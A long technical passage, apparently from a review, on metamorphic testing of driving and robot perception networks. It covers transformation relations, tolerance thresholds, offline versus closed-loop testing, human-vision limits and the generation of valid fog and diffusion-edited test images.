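| Task | Transformation | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add light fog | The angle stays within the tolerance |
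| Steering | Mirror left to right | The angle changes sign |
| Classification | Darken slightly | The class stays the same |
| Detection | Shift the image | The boxes shift by the same number of pixels |
| Detection | Make fog denser | The detection distance does not grow |
| Segmentation | Mirror left to right | Each pixel's class moves to the mirrored pixel |
| Segmentation | Brighten slightly | Every pixel keeps its class |
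| Depth | Brighten slightly | Every pixel keeps its distance |
| Depth | Mirror left to right | The distances move to the mirrored pixels |
| Tracking | Remove every second frame | Each object keeps its identity |
| Tracking | Play the video backwards | The same objects appear, with their paths reversed |

The relation in each row holds only under certain conditions. Valle and colleagues mention that an object recognition system should find the same objects when a video is played backwards. The relation is less certain for a tracker, because many trackers predict where an object will go next, and it is reasonable for them to predict badly when a motorway full of cars appears to reverse at full speed.

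The depth rows omit enlarging the picture for a similar reason. A picture enlarged to twice its size could come from a camera with a longer lens, with every distance unchanged, or, roughly, from a camera at half the distance. The tester can write the relation only if the network also receives the camera's settings.

### Transformations that change the correct answer

When an image of an empty bend is mirrored, the sign of the steering angle should flip. This relation can fail when the image contains traffic, because mirroring a German motorway puts everyone on the left. If the source image shows a car keeping correctly to the right-hand lane, the mirrored image shows it on the wrong side of the road, and under German rules it should move over instead of continuing on the mirrored path. If the developers intend the system only for countries that drive on the right, many mirrored images are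 not valid inputs.

Mirroring also causes problems for traffic signs, because its effect on the correct class depends on the sign. A plain "yield" triangle looks the same in a mirror, so its class should not change. A "keep right" arrow becomes a "keep left" arrow, which the tester can handle by having *S* swap the two classes. A mirrored "STOP" or speed limit sign is no longer a proper sign, so there is no correct class to require.

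Rotation is harder to specify for steering. A road image rotated by 30 degrees could come from a level car with a crooked camera, in which case the steering angle should stay the same, or from a car leaning on a very steep slope, in which case it should be different. The tester cannot tell which from the image alone, and so cannot define *S*. This is why DeepTest needed a filter for its rotated images.

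The same rotation is easy to handle for segmentation, since every labelled pixel rotates with the image. Detection falls in between. If an elliptical object has a bounding box 100 pixels wide and 40 high, then after a 30-degree rotation the smallest upright box that encloses the rotated box measures about 107 by 85 pixels, but the smallest upright box around the object measures about 89 by 61. The IoU of these two upright boxes is 0.60, so a tester who uses the larger one as the expected output and requires a close match will report a correct detector as faulty.

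For fog, the appropriate relation depends on which output the tester checks. Fog does not move the lane, so a system that locates lane markings should report the same position as long as the markings are visible. But a driver should slow down in fog, so if the whole driving output had to stay the same, a car that slowed down would fail and one that kept its speed would pass. The tester has to split the requirement into invariance for the lane position and an order relation for the speed, which must not rise as the fog gets denser. The order relation still allows a car not to slow down at all. To require a particular reduction, the tester needs a number from a traffic rule or an engineering decision.

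### What these relations cannot express

The invariance, box-shifting and inclusion relations cannot express what a pedestrian is. Suppose somebody edits a detector to swap its car and pedestrian labels. The edited detector satisfies these relations wherever the original did, because the swap changes both outputs in each pair in the same way.

These relations also cannot express whether an object is present. A detector that never reports an object satisfies all three, since the empty set is a subset of every set and an empty list of boxes stays empty after a shift. A tester who inserts a pedestrian into the image knows that pedestrian is present and can require a box for it, but learns nothing about the people already in the scene.

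When nobody knows how a transformation changes the correct answer, the tester can guess and treat the guess as a hypothesis. In the procedure from Zhang's thesis, if the NIO system violates a hypothesised relation, the tester checks the specification or asks the developers whether the system or the guess is wrong. The hypothesis becomes a relation only after this check. This procedure works for a parking function with a written specification, but for a rotated road image, nobody may know whether the system or the guess is wrong.

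### Relations from traffic rules

Li and colleagues counted 75 papers on systematic ways to generate relations by the end of 2023, 57 from 2019 or later. In driving, people still wrote most relations by hand. *AutoMT* reviewed earlier work and found nine general relations that did not overlap, such as adding a vehicle, a pedestrian or a traffic light, or changing the weather to rain or snow.

*AutoMT* takes its relations from traffic law instead. The team identified 38 German and 72 Californian rules in official rulebooks. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) then turned each rule into a fixed-form sentence that specified a type of road, something to add or replace in the scene, and the expected behaviour. The rule about stopping at a red light became: given that the car approaches an intersection, when the tool adds a red light, then the car should slow down. The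 main behaviours available were slowing down, turning left, turning right and keeping the current motion.

*AutoMT* had GPT-4o answer three yes-or-no questions about each candidate: whether the rule mentions all three parts, whether the relation and the rule support each other, and whether the parts are consistent. It kept the candidate with the fewest negative answers. This check can remove invented content, but it compares the relation with the wording of the rule, not with how people drive.

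Three experts in metamorphic testing then rated how well the relations matched the rules, and they agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. The published percentages all fit 90 ratings per region, which suggests that each expert rated 30 relations per region rather than the full 38 and 72.

Two of the rejected relations follow from real traffic rules but lack a precondition on the car's speed. One required the car to slow down when the tool adds a 50 km/h sign, which makes no sense if the car is already travelling at 40 km/h. The other required the car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, so a car waiting at the junction would have to stay there. *AutoMT* tries to supply this precondition later, when a language model picks a relation to suit each recorded scene, taking into account the car's speed and steering.

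*AutoMT* tested six driving networks on 217 German and 167 Californian scenes. An automatic check accepted 40.7% of the German follow-up tests and 47.9% of the Californian ones. Most rejections occurred because the image editor had not made the requested change. With the nine handwritten relations, the check accepted 50.4% of the German tests and 38.8% of the Californian ones. *AutoMT*'s valid tests were more varied, with 46 different changes to the scene.

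Its tests also produced the highest share of violations for every network in both regions, between 9.1% and 27.8%. The "up to 20.55%" in the abstract is a gap in percentage points over another method that used a language model. The gap over the handwritten relations ranged from 1.08 to 14.28 points. More violations do not necessarily mean better relations, since a wrong relation also produces violations.

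The team therefore showed 118 pairs of videos to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's predicted motion was reasonable. The drivers' judgement matched the result of the relation check in 66.2% of cases. About 50% would match by chance, given how often the drivers rejected the motion and how often the relations were violated. Drivers considered the motion acceptable in about a third of the cases that violated the relations, and unacceptable in about a third of those that satisfied them. They also agreed only moderately with one another, so their judgement is not a firm ground truth either.

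Two of the disagreements show how much the result depends on the expected change. In one, the tool changed the weather to snow and the network kept the same speed, which violated the relation, but the drivers thought the road was safe enough. In the other, the network slowed down for a red light, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop. The traffic rule also requires stopping, but the relation had weakened this to slowing down.

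### Relations from language models

A language model can also propose relations without starting from a rulebook. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, asked GPT-4 for five relations for an automated parking function and compared them with five that GPT-3.5 had produced earlier. Both models are long out of date. Experts scored each relation from 0 to 5 on seven criteria. GPT-4's relations averaged 24.0 out of 35, compared with 22.2 for GPT-3.5's. About two thirds of the gain came from clarity, which rose from 2.8 to 4.0 because GPT-3.5's relations had often read like ordinary specifications rather than relations between tests.

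Correctness rose only from 3.2 to 3.4, and usefulness stayed at 3.0. Every relation received full marks for computational feasibility, which inflates both totals. Novelty accounted for most of the remaining gain but rose only from 1.0 to 1.6, because the literature already contained similar relations, such as changes of weather and time of day. Low novelty matters less for a requirement than for a research paper, since a familiar relation can still be the right requirement.

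Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing autonomous driving simulations*, used generated relations to look for faults in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They configured a version of ChatGPT with two general patterns. Strengthening a factor that matters should produce the same or a stronger reaction, and a negligible change should make no difference. Experts then refined the relations it proposed, and a program turned them into simulated scenes. The team found four defects, all in the simulator rather than in a perception system.

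Zhang's thesis describes how much the experts contributed. The model generated five relations for the part of CARLA that judges whether a drive was successful, and none exposed a fault. Zhang extended one of them so that the result also had to stay the same when a script drove the car instead of the autopilot. The extended relation exposed a fault in the maximum speed check, which compared the limit with the car's current speed, so a car that had been speeding and then slowed down could pass.

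In a second defect, CARLA's autopilot ran a red light when it started within a certain range of the stop line. Zhang predicted that a car starting closer to the junction would also run the light, since it would have no more time to react, but that car stopped correctly. The speed records showed that the first car had braked but rolled slightly over the line, after which the software no longer applied the red light to it. The prediction that a car will run a red light is not a requirement, but testing it helped to find the cause.

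### Robots that act on pictures and instructions

Valle and colleagues applied relations to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "pick the apple" and output movements for a robot arm. The usual oracle checks only the final state of a simulation, for example whether the robot is holding the apple, so it does not detect whether the arm took a strange route or hit something on the way. The relations compare the whole path of the gripper instead.

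The Fréchet distance measures the difference between two paths. If a person walks one path and a dog walks the other, both at any speed but never backwards, it is the length of the shortest leash that could connect them the whole way. Three of the five relations require this distance to stay below a tolerance δ when the tester replaces a verb with a synonym ("grab the apple"), adds an object that should not be in the way, or slightly changes the lighting.

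The fourth relation requires the distance between the paths to be at least δ when the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple". A larger δ makes this relation stricter and the first three looser. A model that always produced the same movement would satisfy the first three relations but fail this one.

The fifth relation moves the target object and limits the change of path from both sides:

α × ‖Δ*p*‖ ≤ distance between the paths ≤ β × ‖Δ*p*‖

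Here ‖Δ*p*‖ is how far the object moved. If the tester moves the apple 3 centimetres sideways and 4 forward, ‖Δ*p*‖ is 5 centimetres. If, for example, α = 0.5 and β = 2, the paths must differ by between 2.5 and 10 centimetres. This is a loose form of equivariance. It suits cases like this one, where the tester knows roughly how much the output should change but has no exact *S* because the arm's joints limit how it can reach the new position.

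The team tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks, such as picking up an object or placing one object on another. They applied all five relations to each of the 1,864 runs that the ordinary oracle had judged successful, which gave 9,320 follow-up runs. They compared three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Oracle only | Relation only | Both | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
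| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

The ordinary oracle failed 4,295 of the follow-up runs, or 46%, although every source run had succeeded. Some of these failures may be questionable, since it is unclear how a check for a lifted apple should apply to a robot told to leave the apple alone. The relations caught many additional cases. Two experts examined a sample of 192 failures and found violations that included inefficient paths, unstable movements and collisions, which the ordinary oracle largely missed.

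The number of violations is less informative than it looks, because Valle and colleagues chose the three tolerances to fall near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. A tolerance at the median makes about half of all pairs fail an invariance relation, however good the robot is. The shares of violations were 77%, 48% and 25%, close to the 80%, 50% and 20% expected from the percentiles alone.

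Adding an object produced the most violations in most comparisons, including 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task at the loosest tolerance. Valle and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to irrelevant objects. They define this relation for objects far from the target, but in the experiment they placed the added object only 10 centimetres away. An object that close might change the correct path for the gripper, so some of these violations may not be faults in the model.

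## How much difference to allow: tolerance thresholds

The choice of λ in DeepTest and ε in DeepRoad changed the number of reported errors several times over, and neither limit is defined by where the car ends up. A tester who writes a relation for a numerical output has to choose such a limit, because almost no network satisfies strict equality. A steering network computes its angle from thousands of pixel values, so nearly any change to the image changes the output a little. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) converted the Udacity images from colour to monochrome and found that the predicted angles moved by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. Strict equality would count nearly all of those pairs as violations, even though the human driver's angle in the same recordings varied by up to about 3 degrees on straight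 road.

A low tolerance flags harmless differences as faults, and a high one misses real faults. Even a tester who knows exactly how much error is acceptable cannot avoid both errors at once.

### Twice the acceptable error

Suppose that the correct angle *y* is the same for both images, and that the developers accept any prediction within *a* degrees of it. If both outputs are acceptable, then

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*T*(*x*))| ≤ |*f*(*x*) − *y*| + |*y* − *f*(*T*(*x*))| ≤ *a* + *a* = 2*a*

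If *a* is the largest acceptable error in the steering angle, two acceptable outputs can differ by as much as 2*a*, because they can err in opposite directions. For example, when *a* is 2 degrees and the road is straight, a network may steer 2 degrees left on the clear image and 2 degrees right on the foggy one. Both angles are acceptable, but they differ by 4 degrees, so a tester who sets the tolerance at *a* will report a fault.

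This cannot happen at a tolerance of 4 degrees. As long as the fog has not changed the correct angle, every violation proves that at least one output is off by more than 2 degrees. But the test also misses more errors. A network that steers 2 degrees left of the correct angle on the clear image can steer 6 degrees left of it on the foggy one and still pass, even though the second error is three times the acceptable size.

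If the source output is within *b* of the truth and the pair passes at a tolerance of ε, the follow-up output is within *b* + ε of the truth. Labels for the source images can make the relation more useful because we can use them to measure *b*. If the network is within 0.5 degrees of the labels on clear images, any pair that passes at a tolerance of 1.5 degrees has an error of at most 2 degrees in fog, although this tolerance will still cause some false alarms.

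### Small steps that add up

The drift that a tester can miss by comparing only neighbouring levels of rain or fog has a simple upper limit. Let *x*₀ be a clear image and *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ the same image in ten steps of thickening fog. If each step passes at ε, then

|*f*(*x*₁₀) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ |*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₀)| + … + |*f*(*x*₁₀) − *f*(*x*₉)| ≤ 10ε

With ε = 0.5 degrees, the angle can move by 5 degrees between the clear image and the densest fog without a violation. The angle would have to move the same way at every step, which is plausible for fog because each step removes more contrast from the same lane markings. Comparing every foggy image with the clear one as well prevents this. If all those pairs pass at ε, the angles at any two fog levels can differ by at most 2ε.

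### From degrees to metres

To judge whether 2 degrees is a lot, an engineer has to work out where the car would go. The kinematic bicycle model is the usual first approximation. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each rolls exactly where it points. If the front wheel is turned by an angle δ and the wheelbase, the distance between the axles, is *L*, the rear axle follows a circle of radius

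*R* = *L* / tan δ

A car that starts out straight at speed *v* has moved sideways after time *t* by

*R* × (1 − cos(*vt*/*R*)) ≈ *v*²*t*² tan δ / (2*L*)

If a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres is travelling along a straight road at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), an error of 2 degrees at the front wheels puts it on a circle with a radius of 2.7 / tan 2° = 77.3 metres. In one second the car covers 20 metres of that circle, turns by nearly 15 degrees and moves about 2.6 metres sideways. A car in the middle of a motorway lane usually has about a metre to spare on each side, so it would already be partly in the next lane.

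The sideways movement grows with the square of the speed, so at 10 metres per second the same error moves the car only 0.65 metres in a second. If the engineer allows half a metre of movement in that time, the tolerance can be about 1.5 degrees at 10 metres per second but only about 0.4 degrees at 20. A single tolerance for all speeds will be too strict in town or too loose on the motorway.

The model leaves out the tyres' sideways slip and the steering's response time. In the 2-degree example, the sideways acceleration is about half that of gravity, and a real car would probably turn somewhat less than the model predicts.

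It also matters whether the network predicts the angle of the steering wheel or of the road wheels. In a typical car, turning the steering wheel by roughly 15 degrees turns the road wheels by 1. If the 2-degree error is at the steering wheel, the road wheels are off by only 0.13 degrees, and the car moves sideways about 17 centimetres in one second instead of 2.6 metres. It is unclear which angle the Udacity data record. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted DeepTest's reading of the scale and could find no other information about the unit.

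They tried to derive their own limit from how far the error would move the car. They considered a car safe up to about 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and calculated that an error of about 2.5 degrees would take it that far in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. This is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, since it would drift 0.98 metres. But if the road wheels were off by 2.5 degrees for that long, the bicycle model gives a drift of about 4 metres for a wheelbase of 2.7 metres. If the limit applies to the angle of the road wheels, it is much too generous for an error that persists.

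### Single frames and whole drives

These calculations all assume that the error lasts. In a moving car, the next camera image shows that the car has drifted, and the network may steer back. It may also steer worse, because its training data rarely covered the car's new position. Tests on recorded images, called offline or open-loop tests, cannot show which happens, since the network's output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated car, so its output does affect the next image.

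Ul Haq and colleagues tested the Udacity networks Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda both offline and in closed loop, in 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed a scenario offline if its steering angles differed by less than 2.5 degrees on average from those the simulator computed from the road. It passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
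|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two verdicts disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios, nearly always because the offline test passed a network that then left its path. In one scenario the error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating. In the two exceptions, the network failed the offline test but passed the closed-loop one because the road ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail. Halving the offline limit to 1.25 degrees changed the counts but not the conclusion. The team also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, under which the offline test could replace the closed-loop one, but no rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

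In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated an earlier version of this study and reached a different conclusion. They objected that an average over the whole drive dilutes the few seconds in which things go wrong. They also pointed out that the reference angles came from an autopilot on a different path, so the angles belonged to different images. They therefore scored only the three seconds before the car left the road and took the correct angle for each frame from the most similar labelled image in the training set.

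Stocco and colleagues used a small remote-controlled car on an 11-metre track, with a simulated twin. They trained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive it, and tested each on 18 drives that failed because of corrupted camera images and 18 that did not fail. The offline verdict matched the outcome in 94% of simulated drives and 83% of physical drives for Autumn, and in 100% and 86% for Chauffeur. When they went back to averaging over the whole simulated drive, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

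The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Large errors tend to occur just before a car leaves the road, and an average over a long recording can hide them. But nobody knows which three seconds to score until the car has left the road, so a tester still cannot use the better agreement to predict failures from recordings alone. On the physical car, the offline test also raised nine false alarms in the 36 drives without a failure. Stocco and colleagues examined Autumn's four false alarms. One cause they found was that the network steered into a bend a few frames before the human had.

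Newer systems plan a path instead of a single angle, and the distance between that path and the human driver's poorly predicts how well they drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven such systems. The one whose paths lay closest to the human's had the second-lowest score in closed-loop simulation. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.36, which is in the expected direction but, with only seven systems, indistinguishable from chance. A measure that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Even so, a very cautious system ranked third on that measure but fifth in closed loop, where it lost points for driving too slowly. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one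 reason distance does badly is that it penalizes valid alternatives to what the human driver did. Distance can still be informative, since the system with the largest distance error in *DriveE2E* (2025) also drove worst.

These studies compared networks with labels or human drivers, not with their own output on a second image, but their results suggest that a tolerance on single frames should come with a limit on errors that persist. Suppose fog shifts the road-wheel angle by 0.8 degrees in every frame, which passes a tolerance of 1 degree. If the shift is always to the left, a car at 20 metres per second drifts about a metre in one second unless something corrects it. If the shift alternates between left and right, most of it cancels out. A tester can catch a persistent shift by averaging the signed differences over a second and setting a tighter limit on the average than on any single frame.

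### Outputs that are either yes or no

A tolerance does not work directly on a yes-or-no output. Most detectors give each box a score between 0 and 1 and report only boxes above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a little fog lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.51 to 0.49, the detector stops reporting the pedestrian. If the score falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the detector still reports the pedestrian, although this drop is a much stronger sign that fog impairs detection.

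If the tester can read the scores, the relation can limit the change in score instead. It can also use two cut-offs, requiring every object that scores at least 0.6 in the source image to score at least 0.4 in the follow-up. This ignores objects that were borderline in the source image. However, the rest of the car may receive only the boxes that score above 0.5. If the braking system acts on those boxes, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 can determine whether the car brakes, so the tester should not dismiss it as noise.

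Cut-offs on overlap have the same effect. In *Generate Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) count an object as detected only if the IoU between the predicted and the true box exceeds 0.5. The problem of twice the acceptable error also arises here. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector places it 3 pixels too far left in one image and 3 pixels too far right in the other. Each predicted box has an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54, with the true one, so both count as correct. But the IoU between the two predicted boxes is only 40/160, or 0.25, so they would violate a relation that required an IoU of 0.5 between them.

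### Comparing rates

A statistical relation compares a rate or distribution over many source inputs with the same quantity over their follow-up inputs, rather than judging each pair separately. For example, it might require a classifier's accuracy on foggy images to stay within 2 percentage points of its accuracy on clear ones. One pedestrian who falls below the cut-off then has little effect on the result, but a general decline shows up.

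The tester needs enough images to distinguish a real decline in accuracy from chance variation. With 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 95%, sampling alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy also stays the same when new errors are matched by an equal number of corrections. For example, fog could make a classifier miss all 20 cyclists in a set of 1,000 images but get 20 more cars right.

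### A limit taken from human vision

Besides setting a tolerance for the output, the tester has to decide how strong the fog may be. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, took this limit from experiments with people. Their principle is that if a change does not affect human decisions, it should not affect the network's decisions either.

The setting of an image filter is a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore defined the visual change Δ*v* between an original *x* and its altered version *x*′ with two existing measures of image quality:

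Δ*v*(*x*, *x*′) = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′) otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original picture's visual information survives in the altered one. The other measure, VSNR, determines whether people can see the change. In the paper's examples, a brightened photograph of a car has a Δ*v* of 0.507, and a heavily blurred version has a Δ*v* of 0.985.

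Hu and colleagues then defined two requirements, both of which compare rates. Correctness preservation requires the network's accuracy on altered images with Δ*v* ≤ *t*c to be at least as high as on the originals, so checking it takes a label for every image. Prediction preservation, which needs no labels, requires the network to keep its original answer on altered images with Δ*v* ≤ *t*p at least as often as on barely altered ones. They needed the barely altered images as a baseline because comparing each original with itself would always give 100%. Neither requirement requires the network to be accurate, and their small example meets the first at 33% accuracy.

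To find *t*c and *t*p, the team recruited about 2,000 people online. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The team tested eight transformations, selected using a checklist of hazards for computer vision. Each transformation had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Five people judged every picture, which gave 80,000 answers. The team then sorted the pairs by Δ*v* and looked for the point at which human performance fell significantly.

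| Transformation | Correctness limit *t*c | Prediction limit *t*p |
|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Most of these limits are high, so people coped with much larger changes than the barely visible ones that many robustness tests use. When image contrast was altered, people began to change their answers at a Δ*v* of 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall significantly until 0.77, presumably because some of the changed answers corrected earlier mistakes.

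Hu and colleagues then checked 13 image classifiers, each on only some of the transformations. They tested the ImageNet classifiers with Gaussian noise, frost, brightness and defocus blur. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, they used contrast, brightness, frost and JPEG compression, with limits from a separate experiment with people. No classifier satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. The check on ResNet50, a widely used network, shows how strict the rule is. For Gaussian noise, the team drew 200 batches of 50 photographs. The network's accuracy was 0.9953 on the originals and 0.9908 on the noisy versions, a loss of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval must not exceed zero:

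0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

This is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails prediction preservation, with 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085. Failing here means only that the data did not show that the requirement holds. The data also do not show that noise makes the network worse, because the loss is smaller than its standard deviation.

Hu and colleagues were not surprised that every classifier failed, since nobody had trained them on such a wide range of changes. The classifiers may also have failed because the requirement is too strict. With the same standard deviation, ResNet50 would have to score 1 percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones to pass, which is impossible because it already gets 99.53% of the clean ones right. The requirement in effect sets the tolerance for the rate at zero, which defeats the purpose of a tolerance. The same data would pass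 if the requirement allowed a loss of 2 percentage points, but would still fail if it allowed only 1.

Prediction preservation frees the tester from labelling each image, but *t*p still depends on human judgement. It is specific to the task, the 200-millisecond glance and the kind of photograph used in the experiment. Hu and colleagues found that the fitted curves behind the limits stayed much the same when they used only 60% of the pictures, so the limits can be reused for new photographs of the same kind. Other kinds need their own limits. For frost, *t*c was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a team building a pedestrian detector would need a new experiment. The limits also describe averages over many pictures, so an alteration may completely hide the car in a photograph even when Δ*v* is below the limit.

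## Making transformed inputs and checking that they are valid

A fog relation can test a network only if the follow-up image shows the same road in fog. If the program that adds the fog also bends the road, a large change in the steering angle may be correct, and no tolerance can make the test valid. Testers therefore have to check the images as well as the outputs.

### Three separate questions

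A tester can ask whether a follow-up image is valid, whether it looks real, and whether the transformation left the correct answer unchanged. An image can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

Suppose developers build a steering network for daytime use, and the source image shows a straight road at noon. One program turns it into a realistic night scene. The road is still straight, but the image is not a valid input because the network does not have to drive at night. Another program draws white streaks over the source image to represent rain but leaves the asphalt dry and the shadows sharp. Daytime rain is among the intended conditions and the road's direction is still clear, but no camera would record such a picture. A third program produces a realistic image of an overcast afternoon in which the road bends to the left. This image is a valid input, but the correct steering angle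 has changed.

Researchers disagree about which inputs count as valid. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. This definition suits classifiers of handwritten digits, which have no list of intended driving conditions, but it would accept the night scene. It also separates validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog can look very unreal and still be recognisable as an animal. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) also measures realism and label preservation separately, but describes cartoon-like images as arguably invalid even when the object is still identifiable.

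Some studies combine realism and truth preservation in a single rating. For example, *AutoMT* asked drivers how realistic its follow-up videos were, and gave "visual quality, consistency with the original video" as examples of what to consider. A low score could therefore mean that the video was blurry or that the scene had changed. According to the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), studies of generated driving scenarios emphasize realism more often than any other quality. For a metamorphic relation, truth preservation matters at least as much, because the expected output depends on it.

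### Filters and a physical model of fog

Simple filters, such as brightening or blurring, usually preserve the ground truth because they leave every object where it was. But a strong filter, or several weak ones combined, can destroy the image's content. Riccio and Tonella found that the brightness operator of one test generator had turned some images almost completely white or black.

Filters are less good at realism, and DeepTest's fog did not thicken with distance as real fog does. The standard physical model of fog includes this effect:

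*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*·(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*)

*J* is the brightness of a pixel in the clear image, *I* is its brightness in fog, and *A* is the brightness of the fog itself. The camera receives a share *t* of the light from the object, and the fog supplies the rest. This share shrinks as the distance *d* to the object or the fog density β increases.

Suppose β is 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. The fog has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. A pedestrian in a dark coat has a brightness of 50 and stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 110, at nearly the same distance from the camera.

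| | *t* | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 1 | 50 | 110 | 60 |
| Fog, 20 m away | 0.55 | 118 | 151 | 33 |
| Fog, 100 m away | 0.05 | 193 | 196 | 3 |

At 20 metres, the pedestrian keeps more than half of the original contrast. At 100 metres, only 3 brightness levels separate the coat from the wall, so it would be unreasonable to require a detector to find this pedestrian. A filter that applied *t* = 0.55 to the whole image would leave a difference of 33 levels at both distances, so a detector could pass the test at 100 metres and still miss everyone at that distance in real fog.

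The model also lets engineers state the limit of a requirement in physical terms, such as fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres, whereas a filter setting has no physical meaning outside the program.

The main difficulty is that the formula requires the distance to every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. If a depth estimator places the distant pedestrian at 50 metres instead of 100, *t* rises to 0.22 and the contrast to 13 levels, more than four times the correct value. The formula also assumes even fog and daylight, so it omits the glow around headlamps. If the source image shows a sunny road, its hard shadows remain in the transformed image, although real fog would make them faint or remove them.

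### Images from generative networks

A generative network can change shadows, wet surfaces and textures together, because it learns from pictures of the target conditions. But it can also change things that the tester wanted to keep. DeepRoad's translation network, for example, could lose trees and cars. Zhang and colleagues showed generated images beside real YouTube frames as evidence of quality, but this comparison only lets readers check whether the images look realistic.

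Diffusion models have largely replaced older generative networks for making transformed inputs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, so it can turn noise into a new image that fits a written description. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses these models to change the scenery in a driving simulator and compares three ways of controlling them.

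In instruction editing, the model receives the simulator's image and a command such as "change season to autumn", and it may alter any pixel. In inpainting, the model repaints everything except the road, which the simulator marks exactly. The third strategy adds a refinement step after inpainting, in which a second model redraws the whole picture, using the edges in the original image as a guide, so that the road and the new scenery fit together better.

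Inpainting preserves the shape of the road by construction, but it also keeps the road's original appearance. A night scene made this way can contain a daylit road. Refinement reduces such mismatches, but it also lets the model change the road.

The team selected 52 conditions, including weather, seasons, times of day, cities and landscapes. They excluded rain and snow because a slippery road may require a different steering angle even if its shape is the same. They kept "winter", although a model prompted with that word may well add snow to the image.

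Baresi and colleagues checked the altered images by using a second neural network to mark the road in the original and altered versions, then comparing the two shapes. They discarded images with a similarity score below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They set this threshold using 150 simulator images that they had sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns.

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image and could generate very different scenery from one frame to the next. The team therefore trained a smaller translation network for each condition and strategy on 2,000 pairs of original and altered images. These networks took about 12 milliseconds per image and produced more consistent frames, so they could run while a simulated car was driving.

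### More failures from less realistic images

Baresi and colleagues then had four lane-keeping networks drive through nine of the conditions. To preserve truth here, the altered picture must show the road the simulated car is on. They counted collisions and departures from the lane instead of comparing pairs of steering angles. The 108 simulations produced 600 failures, compared with 31 under the simulator's own weather and lighting.

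| Strategy | Images the validator rejected | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from instruction editing, which people rated as the least realistic strategy and whose images were furthest from the networks' training data. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the networks even when the road is correct. In all 411 failures, the simulated car left its lane or hit something, but a camera might never produce the images that caused many of them.

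The effect differed between networks. DAVE-2 had 107 failures with instruction editing and 4 with refined inpainting. A newer network built on a vision transformer, an architecture that relates all parts of an image to one another, had 49 and 46 respectively. Artefacts of instruction editing therefore plausibly explain most of DAVE-2's failures, but not most of the transformer's.

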